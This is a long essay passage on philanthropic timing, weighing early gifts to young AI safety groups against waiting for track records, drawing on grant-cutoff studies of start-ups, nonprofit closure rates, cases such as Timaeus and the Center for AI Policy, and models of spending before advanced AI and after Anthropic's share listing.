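### How waiting can reward early luck

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of ways to fund science, accepts that good researchers should win more grants but warns that the feedback can exaggerate real differences between people. Donors who wait for results can unintentionally add to this feedback. Suppose the earlier example's figures (good records for 80% of strong groups and 30% of weak ones) apply only to groups that had enough money. For groups that didn't, suppose the figures are 30% and 20%, because even an excellent team achieves little on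 evenings and weekends.

Imagine 200 young groups, half of which happened to get money early. Each half contains 30 strong groups and 70 weak ones:

| | Had money | Had no money |
|---|---|---|
| Strong groups with a good record | 24 | 9 |
| Weak groups with a good record | 21 | 14 |
| Strong groups with a poor record | 6 | 21 |
| Weak groups with a poor record | 49 | 56 |

A donor who looks only at records sees 132 groups with poor records, 20% of which are strong groups. A gift to one of the 132 would do about two units of good on average, so the donor rejects them all and gives to the fallback instead. The donor thereby rejects 21 of the 30 strong groups without money but only six of the 30 with it. The rejected groups start the next year without money again, and their records fall further behind.

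A donor who also considers whether a group had funding would decide differently. Of the 77 unfunded groups with poor records, 27% are strong, so a gift to one of them does about 2.7 units of good, slightly more than the fallback. The donor would therefore do better to fund an unfunded group whatever its record. Watching the group work for a year without money has no value, even if it is certain to survive, because its record wouldn't change the decision.

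This problem is worse the more a group's output depends on money. A policy group might need little more than two salaries, while a group that trains its own AI models can't begin without computing time. Donors can ask what a group spent and how many people worked full-time, then compare its results with those of groups that had similar resources. Two good papers from three part-time volunteers may be better evidence than five from a team of 12.

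### Small groups in a fast-changing field

The studies of founders and scientists followed individuals, and Nanda and colleagues cite evidence that even among venture capital firms, most of the persistence comes from individual partners. In a four-person AI safety group, one resignation can remove the person responsible for most of the record. A donor reading a group's two-year-old paper should find out whether its main authors still work there. If they have left to start a new group, their record may predict that group's work better than the old one's.

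A record can also lose its value when the field changes. A group might earn a strong record by building a test for dangerous behavior that every new model then passes, or by perfecting a safety method for a kind of AI system that companies stop making. The group's members may still be good at their work, but part of their success came from working on the right problem at the right time, as it did for the founders of computer companies in 1983. The venture capital firms that had done well early showed no special ability to find the next promising area.

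In the donor's example, if there is an even chance that the field changes enough to make the record irrelevant, the chance that a group with a good record is strong falls from 53% to 42%. The value of the record falls from 0.775 units to 0.25, and the break-even loss from a year's delay falls from about 20% to 8%. With a one-in-five chance of such a change, the break-even loss would be about 16%.

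A track record can still be useful after some changes. A group that noticed early that its method was failing, published the negative result and moved to a better problem has shown that it can recognize failure and change course, which a donor can't learn from a list of successful papers. A donor can ask what the group stopped doing in the past year, and why. A group that has only ever worked on one agenda can't answer from experience, so the donor has to judge the agenda itself. Ten more papers on that agenda would help little if AI companies are about to abandon the systems it was designed for.

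## Whether early money decides which organizations survive

A track record can help a donor only if the young group lasts long enough to produce one. In the running example, waiting a year is better than giving now only if the group has at least a 39% chance of surviving without the gift, or 65% if delay reduces the gift's value by a tenth. The donor also needs to know how much the gift would raise the group's chance of survival, since some groups will survive or close whether or not they receive it.

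The best measurements come from start-ups, where researchers can compare firms that just won early funding with firms that just missed it.

### Energy firms that just won or just missed a grant

The US Department of Energy gives small firms Phase 1 grants, which had reached $150,000 by 2013, to test whether a new technology works. About ten firms enter each competition. Officials rank them using reviews by three outside experts, and a separate office decides how many to fund, usually one or two. The officials don't know this number when they rank the firms, so *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) could compare firms ranked just above the funding cutoff with those just below it.

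Winning a grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital. An earlier draft, Howell's *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), reported a rise from 10% to 19%, with more than two-thirds of the gain coming within two years. Howell found no sign that winners took this investment away from losing applicants, but couldn't test whether they took it from firms that never applied.

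The effect on survival is less certain. In the published paper's online appendix, Howell gives several estimates of how much more likely winners were to stay in business, ranging from 11 to 18 percentage points. The 2014 draft put the gain at about 4 points, an estimate too imprecise to show any effect. The published survival estimates closest to the line also cover only 1,212 applications, compared with 1,872 for venture capital. Any single figure from this research is therefore only a rough guide for donors.

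Even by the larger estimates, the grant didn't change whether most firms survived. In a graph in the draft, about 70% of firms just below the line had survived to 2014, compared with about 85% of those just above it. If the grant caused that whole difference, it saved about 15 of every 100 winners. Another 70 would have survived anyway, and 15 closed despite the money. At $150,000 a grant, each additional survivor cost about $1 million, although the grants also helped firms that would have survived without them.

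A 70% chance of survival would justify waiting in the donor's example, even with a 10% loss from delay. But half of these firms were at least six years old, and roughly half had sold a product or service. A one-year-old non-profit with no customers probably has a lower chance of survival.

The grants did more for younger firms. Winning raised the chance of venture capital by 16.8 percentage points for firms less than three years old, but by only 4.7 points for firms that were ten or older. The effect was also larger when investors across the country were making fewer deals, as one would expect if the grants were replacing scarce money. Yet it was larger in cities where venture capital was plentiful. One possible reason is that a firm in a city with few investors may have nobody to show a promising test result to. Similarly, a first gift to an AI safety group working on something no large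 funder supports could pay for a year's work without leading to a second gift.

### Start-ups that angel investors almost funded

Angel investors put their own money into start-ups and often give advice and introductions too. *The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance* (Kerr, Lerner and Schoar, 2014) studied start-ups that had pitched to two groups of angels, in southern California and Boston. Members of the Californian group recorded which start-ups interested them. The group funded 17% of the start-ups that interested 15 to 19 members, but 38% of those that interested 20 to 24. Start-ups in these two ranges had similar numbers of employees, worked in similar industries and were at similar stages.

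The 2010 working paper by Kerr and colleagues covers 130 start-ups that pitched between 2001 and 2006. Start-ups above the threshold were 33 percentage points more likely than those below it to receive the angels' money, and 23 points more likely to be still operating in 2010. Dividing 23 by 33, as in the "fuzzy" method described earlier, implies that the funding raised the chance of survival by about 70 points.

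The estimated gain of 70 points is hard to believe. A direct comparison of funded and unfunded start-ups in the same sample gives a gap of 28 points. With so few start-ups, the estimate's margin of error is more than 50 points in either direction, so the data would also fit a gain of 20. The study gives good evidence that early backing helped these start-ups survive, but it can't show by how much.

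The effect in this sample is probably larger than a typical donor should expect, for two reasons. Kerr and colleagues excluded start-ups that had withdrawn their pitches, mostly because venture capital firms had funded them, so the remaining start-ups had no better offer. The two angel groups were also among the largest and most established in the country, as Kerr and colleagues noted in a 2011 revision, and most other groups probably help less.

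The results for later funding differ from Howell's. Start-ups that had received the angels' money were 44 percentage points more likely to raise money elsewhere afterwards, but around the threshold the gap was only 11 points, with a margin of error of about 20. Much of the 44-point gap may therefore reflect which start-ups the angels chose rather than the effect of their money. A donor who backed a group early and then saw larger funders follow can easily overestimate how much the early grant helped, for the same reason.

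### Salaries, demonstrations and signals

A first grant can keep a group going by paying its salaries. It can also pay for a demonstration that persuades later funders, or signal to them that someone well informed thinks the group is good. A donor nobody has heard of can pay for salaries and a demonstration but can't provide that signal.

Salaries are the simplest case. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell describes research with J. David Brown in which small firms spent part of their grants on pay, especially for long-serving employees. These employees seem to have accepted low pay at first in return for more later, in effect lending the firm money. Founders of a new non-profit often do the same, but the non-profit can't later be sold to repay them.

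Howell thinks demonstrations explain most of the grants' effect on venture capital. Oscilla Power, which makes electricity from ocean waves, won a Phase 1 grant in May 2011 for engineering and prototype tests. It raised $1.6 million from investors that November, and its chief executive said the test work had helped. Across the sample, grant winners produced about 2.7 times as many patents as losing applicants within three years. The AI safety equivalent might be a working test for deception in AI models that a larger funder can try.

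Howell also looked for evidence that the grants signaled quality to investors. If officials could recognize better firms, higher-ranked firms should have attracted more investment than lower-ranked firms on the same side of the cutoff. They didn't, so a rational investor had no reason to treat a grant as a sign of quality. Nearly all of the 30 or so investors Howell interviewed said they ignored the grants. Similarly, Santoleri et al. found that European firms that received an official stamp of quality but no money did not improve their performance.

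Signals may matter more in AI safety, where a handful of large funders know one another and have few finished projects to judge. An early award may attract later money even if the work doesn't improve, as with researchers who narrowly won Dutch grants. But if a group needs a respected specialist's endorsement, the specialist can publish a recommendation, and the donor's money can go to groups that need it for salaries.

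The Department of Energy's larger Phase 2 grants, worth $1 million each, had no measurable effect on later venture capital. That suggests the first small test mattered more than the amount of money. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because 37% of Phase 1 winners, including many of the most successful, never applied for Phase 2. About 19% of those firms raised venture capital within two years of their first grant, compared with 8% of the firms that won Phase 2. Howell still concluded that more one-time grants to small, young firms might do more for innovation than fewer, larger ones, according to NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups*.

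### How often non-profits close

Non-profits as a whole close less often than donors might expect from the argument for early giving. In Los Angeles County, about 14% of human service non-profits disbanded between 2002 and 2011, or roughly 1.7% a year. Around Montreal, 7.6% of non-profits, cooperatives and similar organizations dissolved between 2007 and 2012, or about 1.6% a year.

To decide whether to wait, a donor needs the survival rate of young groups that a funder has just turned down. The rates above include organizations that have existed for decades, and most of the survivors had income throughout. New organizations generally close more often than old ones, a pattern that organizational researchers call the "liability of newness". A donor who applied those rates to a young AI safety group would give it a 98% chance of surviving the year and would nearly always wait, which would be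 a mistake.

A group can also fail without closing. If three of its four members leave, most studies would still count it as a survivor, but it won't produce the work the donor was waiting to see. Conversely, a start-up's product and team may continue after another company buys it. Kerr and colleagues counted an acquired start-up as alive if the deal looked like a success, for example because the price was high, but not if only its assets were sold. A donor gains more by asking whether the people who would do the work will still be doing it in a year.

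### What happened to AI safety groups that needed money early

Timaeus is the clearest case of early money coming before a large success. According to *'GiveWell for AI Safety'*, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded it several months after Manifund's donors gave it a start-up grant. The order of events doesn't show that the first grant caused the second. Without the first grant, Coefficient might still have funded the founders, and the work would have happened a few months later, or the founders might have given up before Coefficient was ready, and none of the later work would have happened.

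The early donors can reasonably claim a share of the credit between those extremes. Suppose there was a 60% chance that Coefficient would have funded the same team a few months later without the first grant. Then there was a 40% chance that Timaeus would not have existed without the early money, and a 60% chance that the money only bought a few months of work. Even 40% of a large success could be an excellent return on $143,000, but if a donor claimed all of it, more than half of the claimed return would have happened anyway.

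A donor who waited for Timaeus to prove itself would have found it harder to help. When *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* surveyed 13 organizations in 2025, Timaeus and Transluce were no longer publicly seeking donations and offered no way to donate online. By then both were easier to judge, but they had less use for a small donor.

Early money doesn't always lead to more. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, began building up its staff in 2023, and its director has described its budget as about $2 million. Its early backers paid for two years of meetings with congressional staff and comments on draft laws, but Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, still refused to fund it. The director said nobody had explained what criteria the funder was using. By 2025 the Center was asking the public for donations.

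The director blames funders for having no written standards and for employing far more people with research backgrounds than political ones. Some of this is plausible, although an organization that a funder has rejected has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation. A funder that mostly employs researchers may misjudge a lobbying group, and refusals are hard to interpret when a funder never says what $2 million should achieve. The director has also written that clearer expectations in 2023 might have led the Center to change its plans or turn down the work altogether. If so, explaining those expectations better at the start could have been more useful than another year of funding.

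How much would be lost by closing a group like the Center depends partly on who else does the same work. If three other organizations already brief the same congressional offices, its staff could join one of them and little would be lost. If it is the only group drafting a particular kind of law, its contacts on Capitol Hill would be hard to rebuild. A donor can find this out by asking congressional staff or competing organizations who they would call if the group were gone.

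Kocherga, a Moscow community center for people interested in rationality and effective altruism (the attempt to find the best ways of doing good), is one of the few groups whose organizer has said plainly that a grant kept it going. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* reports the organizer's account that $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund sustained Kocherga until 2020, when it became financially independent. It then moved online, where it was running eight to 12 events a week, with 100 to 120 registrations, and some paid training.

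If the organizer is right, the grant was an efficient way to save Kocherga, because it kept the organization running until it no longer needed donors. But the only evidence is the grantee's own account, and grantees tend to be generous about what their grants achieved. Sempere rated the project as successful as expected but thought the case for its impact was about the same as it had been three years earlier. Kocherga had shown that it could survive and attract people, but it hadn't shown much about whether those people went on to do valuable things, so a donor who had waited to find out would still not have known.

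*‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* classes Apart Research among the groups that support other people's safety work. Apart was also appealing for donations in 2025. A public appeal shows that a group wants money but not what will happen if it doesn't get enough. Some groups would close, while others would hire one fewer person. Programs that run in rounds, such as AI Safety Camp, may be able to skip a year and come back if the organizers are still available. Donors should ask how many months a group's savings will last, which applications are still pending and what it would cut first.

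### When another funder would have paid, or the founders would have moved on

A gift can still do good even if someone else would have made it. If a donor's $100,000 replaces money from Coefficient Giving, Coefficient has $100,000 more for its next-best grant. The donor has in effect funded that grant, which may be good but probably isn't the one they had in mind.

Early money often goes to projects that would have gone ahead without it. More than 14 countries and most US states give tax credits to angel investors. Howell and colleagues found that the American credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18% but didn't seem to produce more high-tech firms or more jobs. Much of the extra investment went to low-growth firms or was relabeled money that friends and insiders would have invested anyway. Howell also found that federal grants seemed to displace private investment among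 larger firms that won many awards. An early gift is most likely to make a difference to a group that is small, new and short of other money.

People also go on to do other things after their group closes. Howell and four colleagues studied what happened to researchers at 22 US universities when federal funding in their fields fell. The researchers' chance of founding a high-tech company nearly halved, but their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent doubled. They published less, and private funders were more likely to own and commercialize their work.

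A safety researcher whose non-profit closes might do useful research at an AI company, but the company would choose the topics and might not publish the results. The loss from closure is the difference between what the group would have done and what its members do instead. It would be small if the members continued the same project at another safety non-profit. It could be large for a group that audits AI companies, since its members couldn't audit those companies independently while working for them.

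A donor who regrets not funding a group before it closed can still fund its founders' next project, if the founders are willing to try again. Start-up founders who had failed once did about as well the next time as first-time founders.

### The groups that left no record

Donors mostly hear about the groups that lasted. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from survivors while ignoring those that disappeared. Suppose a donor looks at the ten most successful AI safety groups and finds that nine of them received a small gift in their first year. Early gifts seem to be essential. But the donor can't tell without knowing what happened to the groups that closed. Here are two histories that would both produce those ten successes:

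| | Succeeded | Closed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First history: early gift | 9 | 81 | 10% |
| First history: no early gift | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Second history: early gift | 9 | 41 | 18% |
| Second history: no early gift | 1 | 49 | 2% |

In the first history, early gifts made no difference. Nine of the ten successful groups had received them only because nearly every group had. In the second, groups with early gifts succeeded nine times as often as groups without them. But the donors might have picked better groups, which is why Howell, like Kerr and colleagues, compared applicants close to the cutoff for funding.

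Survivorship bias can make early giving look better or worse than it is. Stories about Timaeus leave out groups that received similar gifts and closed quietly, which makes early gifts look too successful. They also leave out excellent teams that never found a first donor, which makes early gifts look less necessary than they were. Teams that never started leave less evidence than groups that closed, because they never had a website.

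Careful researchers have trouble with this too. Kerr and colleagues used website traffic to test whether start-ups above the funding threshold grew faster. They could compare traffic in 2008 and 2010 for only 58 of the 130 start-ups, because the others had no measurable site in at least one of those years. They then made a second comparison, which included 91 start-ups by counting a site that had vanished by 2010 as a decline and a new one as an improvement. Howell surveyed grant winners about how they had used the money, but could contact only firms that were still in business, and 94 of the 347 replied.

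AI safety donors could do something similar by counting a group's closure as an outcome. They could start with every group that applied to a fund in one year, including those it rejected, rather than with today's well-known groups, and check two years later which ones still existed and what their founders were doing. Manifund's proposals are public from the beginning, so an outsider could attempt this there without private files. Detecting a difference between, say, 70% and 85% survival would take about 120 groups on each side of the funding decision. One year of close decisions probably wouldn't provide that many, but several funders might reach that number by pooling their data over a few years.

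Until somebody does this, a donor can ask a grantmaker how many of the groups it rejected two years ago are still operating. If most are, groups can evidently survive rejection, and waiting is safer than they claim when they ask for money. If most have closed, the donor should ask whether they ran out of money or their idea failed.

### When early need outweighs the case for waiting

A group's savings are the easiest thing for a donor to check. A group with 18 months of savings will probably still exist in a year, so the donor can wait for its results at little risk. But a group has less time than its savings would cover, because people start looking for other jobs before their last paycheck. A group with six months of savings may begin losing staff in three months.

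Other funders can also make waiting safe, but only if they pay. This year, some grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators had recommended fell through. A group that describes Coefficient Giving as "interested" has much less protection than one with a signed two-year grant. If a funder's decision is due in March and the group's money runs out in January, a gift that covers two months of salaries may do as much for the group's survival as one that covers a year.

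Some founders can work unpaid because they have savings or another job. Their organization may survive without an early donation, but the donor may learn little from a year of spare-time work. Waiting makes more sense if the next step is cheap, such as writing a policy proposal or a small piece of software. Two people can do either in their spare time and show the donor the result, but they can't run experiments that need $50,000 of computing time.

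A gift may also be too small to determine whether a group survives. If a group needs $400,000 to continue and has raised $100,000, another $100,000 may only postpone closure by a few months. If it had already raised $300,000, the same gift could keep it open.

The earlier rescue example assumed that the gift guaranteed the group's survival, which real gifts don't. Suppose again that keeping a strong group alive leads to another 10 units of good in later years, and suppose also that the first year's work gets done either way. If the gift only raises the group's chance of surviving from 70% to 85%, as in Howell's graph, giving now is worth 5.55 units and waiting is worth 5.49, so the choice hardly matters. If the gift raises the chance from 10% to 60%, giving now is worth 4.8 units and waiting only 2.9.

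Those figures assume a 30% chance that the group is strong. If the chance is only 10%, even a gift that is certain to save the group is worth two units, counting the later years. The fallback is worth 2.5, so it is the better choice even if the group will close without the gift.

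## Estimates of how learning compares with the cost of delay

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much good is lost with each year of delay, which the examples so far have assumed to be a figure such as 10%. Donors and researchers have tried to estimate that loss, or to compare it with the value of what donors learn while they wait, and their results differ greatly. In one model, money given ten years later does nine times as much good on average. In another, AI safety funders should in some cases spend about 35% of their capital every year. The two models define learning differently and make different assumptions about when advanced AI will arrive.

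### If learning outweighs everything else

In 2018, Philip Trammell, an economist who has worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, made one of the strongest claims for waiting. He wrote that for almost anyone trying to do the most good, learning "should swamp all else". In his view, nobody could forecast the long-run effects of a gift, so a gift was about as likely to do harm as good. He thought donors could therefore only invest and wait, or perhaps pay for research into which causes matter most.

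If a gift is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, giving now does no good on average. A donor who waits for evidence that is right only 60% of the time, and gives only if it is favorable, does one unit of good on average. Waiting is then better unless the delay destroys all of the gift's value.

Donors who think that testing AI models for dangerous behavior is more likely to help than harm expect funding it now to do some good, which they could lose by waiting. A year of papers from one safety group would do little to resolve Trammell's doubts, which were about the long-run effects of charity in general.

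Trammell quantified how a patient donor gains from other investors' impatience, but not the value of learning. If investments return 7% a year, and 2 points of that exist only because most investors prefer to have things sooner, then the cost of helping people rises by 5% a year and a patient donor can do 2% more good by waiting a year. He later clarified that this argument doesn't apply to research funding. He also agreed with a reader that paying for research might be better than waiting, though he saw few good opportunities to do so at the time.

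### Ten years of waiting

Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020) did put numbers on learning. Founders Pledge is a non-profit whose members, mostly entrepreneurs, promise to donate part of their profits. It imagined a member called Mary, who has $1 million and wants to do as much long-term good as possible. She can give it away today or invest it in shares and give it away in ten years. The model multiplies three factors:

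Impact of giving in ten years ÷ impact of giving today = financial returns × persistence × change in cost-effectiveness

Persistence is the extent to which the money will still go to high-impact work after ten years, since a donor who waits could lose it or change her values. Founders Pledge estimated a 70% chance that waiting would do more good than giving today. It estimated that waiting would do nine times as much good on average, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to almost 40 times.

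The average is so high because of a few very large outcomes. The results resemble a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve. A log-normal curve with the same 90% interval has an average of about 10, a median of only 2, and a 65% chance that waiting is better. Fewer than one in five of its outcomes reach the average, and the largest 5% account for more than half of it.

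Investment returns explain most of the 70%. Founders Pledge noted that money in a share index has typically doubled over ten years, before inflation, so in a typical outcome Mary may have more money to give. The average of nine depends mainly on the change in cost-effectiveness, which Founders Pledge estimated partly from a survey of experts. Most of them thought that exogenous learning would do the most to improve the opportunities available in ten years, and many saw a meaningful chance that it would make those opportunities more than ten times as cost-effective. But Founders Pledge warned of important limitations in its sample and methods. It also thought the best available opportunities could plausibly get worse, because other donors might fund the best ones first.

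The model's estimates are lower for causes that researchers already understand better. The average was 2.1 for helping people alive today, where waiting was better in half of cases, and 4.2 for reducing animal suffering, where waiting was better in 60% of cases. AI safety is a young field, so this pattern suggests that its donors still have a lot to learn. But the experts were asked about the best opportunities anyone might find in ten years, not about how much a donor would learn by watching one group for a year.

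Founders Pledge also left out what it called "investment-like giving opportunities", whose main purpose is to make more money or people available for good work later. A gift that pays a new organization to train researchers could be one. Founders Pledge thought such gifts might do at least as well as investing, because people could learn more before using the resources the gifts created. The average of nine is therefore weak evidence against early gifts of this kind.

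### One commenter's arithmetic for a single year

A much simpler estimate comes from the 2025 online discussion about selling AI company shares. One commenter used invented numbers to compare the cost of a year's delay with the benefit of staying flexible:

1. $1 for the donor's favorite project today is worth as much as $1.70 for the same project in a year.
2. $1.70 that must go to that project in a year is worth as much as $1.40 that can go anywhere, because the donor may by then prefer something else.
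3. $1 today is therefore worth as much as $1.40 of flexible money in a year.

The donor should wait only if the money would earn more than 40% in that year. Without the benefit of flexibility, it would have to earn more than 70%.

In this example, flexibility makes each later dollar worth 1.70 ÷ 1.40, or 1.21 times as much. That 21% gain is close to the 26% gain in the young group example, where a year's record raised the expected good from 3 units to 3.775. At the commenter's cost of delay, a donor waiting for that record would need a return of 1.70 × 3 ÷ 3.775 − 1, or 35%. Even a donor who expected perfect information would need a return of about 7%. So if the 70% figure is right, learning about one group is almost never enough by itself to justify waiting. But this result depends mostly on that figure, for which the commenter gave no evidence.

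Another person in the discussion said they had put a good part of their wealth into a donor-advised fund in 2024, then decided a year later that the best opportunities were ones such a fund couldn't support. In the United States, money in these funds can go only to tax-deductible charities, which can do only limited lobbying. The donor had learned something valuable by waiting, but could no longer act on it with the money in the fund. Someone replied that the donor might have learned the same thing sooner by trying to choose a gift in 2024.

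Donors who wait in order to keep their options open should therefore check that their money stays flexible. If it is already in a donor-advised fund, they could try a swap suggested in the discussion, in which another donor gives to the lobbying group and they give to that donor's charity.

### How fast to spend before advanced AI arrives

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) estimates how quickly AI safety funders should spend their money. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and wants to maximize the chance that AGI goes well.

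Each year, the funder can save money or spend it on research and influence, which together determine how prepared the world is. Research includes technical knowledge and skilled people, while influence means control over how companies develop AI, for example through personal contacts or laws. As preparation increases, the chance that AGI goes well barely rises at first, then rises quickly, then levels off. For each year, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance that it goes well, and adds up the results.

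The main inputs are guesses:

| Input | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Money for AI safety in 2022 | $4 billion | $1–15 billion |
| Current yearly growth of that money | 20% | 5–40% |
| Growth in research if spending doubles | 1.23 times as much | 1.07–1.52 times |
| Growth in influence if spending doubles | 1.15 times as much | 1.07–1.41 times |
| Time for research to lose half its value | 23 years | 3.5–69 years |
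| Time for influence to lose half its value | 2.8 years | 12 weeks–4.6 years |
| Yearly discount for other disasters | 2% | 0.5–5% |

The best share of the money to spend each year until 2030 depends on when AGI is likely to arrive and how hard it is to make safe:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
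| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

If AGI is likely to arrive soon, savings have little time to grow. If it is distant and hard to make safe, the funder does better by saving until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. Cook and Corlouer estimate that actual spending in 2022 was at most 3% a year, below every figure in the table.

The precision is misleading, because the model has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook chose the values and said he had spent at least five minutes on each, but sometimes no more. The wealth estimate behind the $4 billion included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the following month. One reader found mistakes that they thought made the numbers unreliable, including a result that changed with the units used for money. Cook replied that the units error shouldn't affect the main results, which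 didn't use that part of the model.

The same reader pointed out that real funders respond to one another, as in the earlier examples of free-riding, so a model with a single funder may not describe them. Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it largely ignores research the funder hasn't paid for.

The model also treats a dollar spent on research as equally productive whoever receives it, so the funder gains nothing by finding out which groups are good. The 35% rate is therefore evidence that delay can greatly reduce what donations achieve, but it doesn't show whether a donor should wait for a particular group's first paper. The rate also applies to all the money in the field, so large funders could spend at that rate while a donor with $100,000 waited a year.

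*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a simpler model with six inputs: starting capital, investment returns, the median and spread of the date of AGI, and the median and spread of the research spending needed to make AGI safe. None of these inputs describes a grantee either.

### What better forecasts of AGI are worth

In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) extended the model to estimate the value of one kind of learning, about when AGI will arrive. A funder who went from being nearly certain that AGI would arrive around 2039 to being nearly certain that it would arrive around 2027 could do about 40% more good by changing how fast they spent. A funder whose beliefs changed in the opposite direction could do about 20% more good.

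Cook found that moving by less than ten percentage points between the two forecasts brought little or no gain, and a funder who began close to 50% could move even further without much effect. Few donors will change their minds by more than that, so a donor has little reason to delay a gift just to read next year's forecasts.

The dates in both models need updating. In October 2022, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040, with a one-in-four chance by 2030. By August 2026, participants in a public argument about when to give were discussing how much to spend before the end of 2029. Even donors whose forecast hasn't changed since 2022 now have less time before the date they expect AGI.

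The effect on a single gift can be estimated roughly. Suppose safety gifts become useless once AGI arrives, and the chance of its arriving is the same every year. If there is an even chance that it arrives within T years:

Loss from a one-year delay = 1 − 0.5^(1/T)

| Years until AGI is as likely as not to have arrived | Good lost through a year's delay |
|---|---|
| 20 | 3% |
| 8 | 8% |
| 4 | 16% |
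| 3 | 21% |
| 2 | 29% |

In late 2022, a donor whose median forecast was the end of 2030 had eight years left, so a year's delay would have reduced the gift's value by 8%. That date is now four years away, and the loss has doubled to 16%. With a 16% loss, waiting for the young group's record in the original example would be worthwhile only if the group had at least an 84% chance of surviving without the gift. If the median is the end of 2029, the loss is 21%, and waiting isn't worthwhile even if the group is certain to survive.

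For donors who are unsure when AGI will arrive, how much waiting matters also depends on whether their money would do more good if AGI comes early or late. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* points out that a later arrival leaves more time to build up resources and understand the problem. A gift that helps only if AGI comes after 2035 loses little from a year's delay, even if the donor thinks AGI will probably come sooner.

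### The money about to arrive from AI companies

Delay can also reduce a gift's value because other donors will have more to give next year. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, considered drawing on his savings to give sooner because he expected many Anthropic employees to become wealthy and support the same causes.

In his example, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and someone with $200,000 can give half each year or all of it now. Giving the second $100,000 now increases this year's funding by 9%, while giving it next year increases that year's funding by only 1%.

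Whether that makes the earlier gift nine times as good depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful. If research grows with spending as Cook and Corlouer guessed, $200,000 given this year would produce about 4.7 times as much research as the same sum given next year. A track record could not make up for that difference in the young group example, where even perfect information makes a gift only 1.6 times as good.

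The 2025 post that started the discussion about selling shares made a similar argument. It said donors were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI safety but had tens of billions, much of it in shares they couldn't easily sell. If donors all held their shares and then sold at the same time, they would compete to fund the same projects. The shares would also rise most if AI advanced quickly, which is when donors would most regret not having given earlier.

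The post argued that early gifts were especially useful in policy. AI safety advocates were spending about $10 million a year to influence US policy, and relationships with officials take years to build. Others in the discussion doubted that money was the constraint. One argued that existing funders could already spend ten times as much if they were willing to take more risks and were better at expanding their grantmaking.

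Both arguments depended on Anthropic employees being able to sell their shares. When Kaufman wrote in December 2025, a prediction market's median date for a stock market listing was June 2027. One commenter on *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* guessed there was a 50% chance that Anthropic would never list. According to Anthropic (2026), it sold shares at $83 each, and they began trading on November 19, 2026, about seven months before the market's median date.

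Most of the charitable money hasn't moved yet. Anthropic staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Most holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, until mid-May 2027 unless the restriction ends early (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of their shares.

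The amount is also uncertain. At the closing price on November 23, the company's charitable fund, employees' pledges and the company's matching contributions were together worth about $144 billion, down from $156 billion four days earlier. The founders' separate pledge, worth $112 billion at the offering price, isn't legally binding, and the charitable fund has no timetable for giving its money away. The Associated Press reports that non-profits working on global health and animal welfare also hope for a share.

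A donor choosing in December 2026 therefore has about five months before most employees can sell. Waiting until March for a group's first paper is much safer than waiting until December 2027, when employees and perhaps the founders would also be giving.

The new money also affects the two groups in the donor's example differently. The older group already has results to show new donors, while the young group may need money now to have results by the time those donors start choosing. If the new donors mostly fund established organizations, a late gift to the young group will still be useful, but only if the group is still open. Kaufman wishes he had given more to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, before Coefficient Giving began to fund it.

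Someone who held Anthropic shares for the past year did well by waiting. Kaufman mentioned a possible valuation of $300 billion, and Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion, so the shares may have grown almost fivefold, allowing for new shares issued since. In his example, that growth would roughly cancel the effect of ten times as much money arriving from other donors. But nobody could have counted on that growth, and donors who held cash didn't benefit from it.

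### Saving for an intelligence explosion

MacAskill went further in 2026, arguing that donors should save most of their money for a period when AI systems rapidly improve and take over much human intellectual work. He made this case in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast discussion of early-stage research. He thinks donors who expect such a period could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100 through investment. The need to hire people also makes it hard for organizations to expand today, and AI workers would remove that need.

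This case depends on gifts still being useful after AGI arrives, contrary to the assumption behind the table of yearly losses. If the most useful spending happens during the intelligence explosion, a donor who gives everything away beforehand has given too soon.

In a draft that Manifund saw, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give about 5% of their money before the end of 2029. Manifund replied, arguing for 30–50%. Over the three years and five months left, ignoring investment growth, MacAskill's figure means giving about 1.5% of the remaining money each year. Manifund's means giving about 10–18%, which is well within the range that Cook and Corlouer recommended.

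Manifund's main argument is that most future AI safety donors already own AI shares, so their money may grow along with that of a donor who waits. Suppose a donor could provide half of all philanthropic funding by giving $1 billion this year. If the donor waits until that money has grown tenfold, the $10 billion could be only 1% of a trillion-dollar total.

A donor's share of the total is a crude measure of impact. But under Cook and Corlouer's guess about research spending, the early $1 billion would still achieve about ten times as much as the later $10 billion. The later gift would do better only if other donors were giving less than about $34 billion a year by then. Manifund's argument could therefore hold with less than a trillion dollars of new giving, but only if the total rose enormously from today's level.

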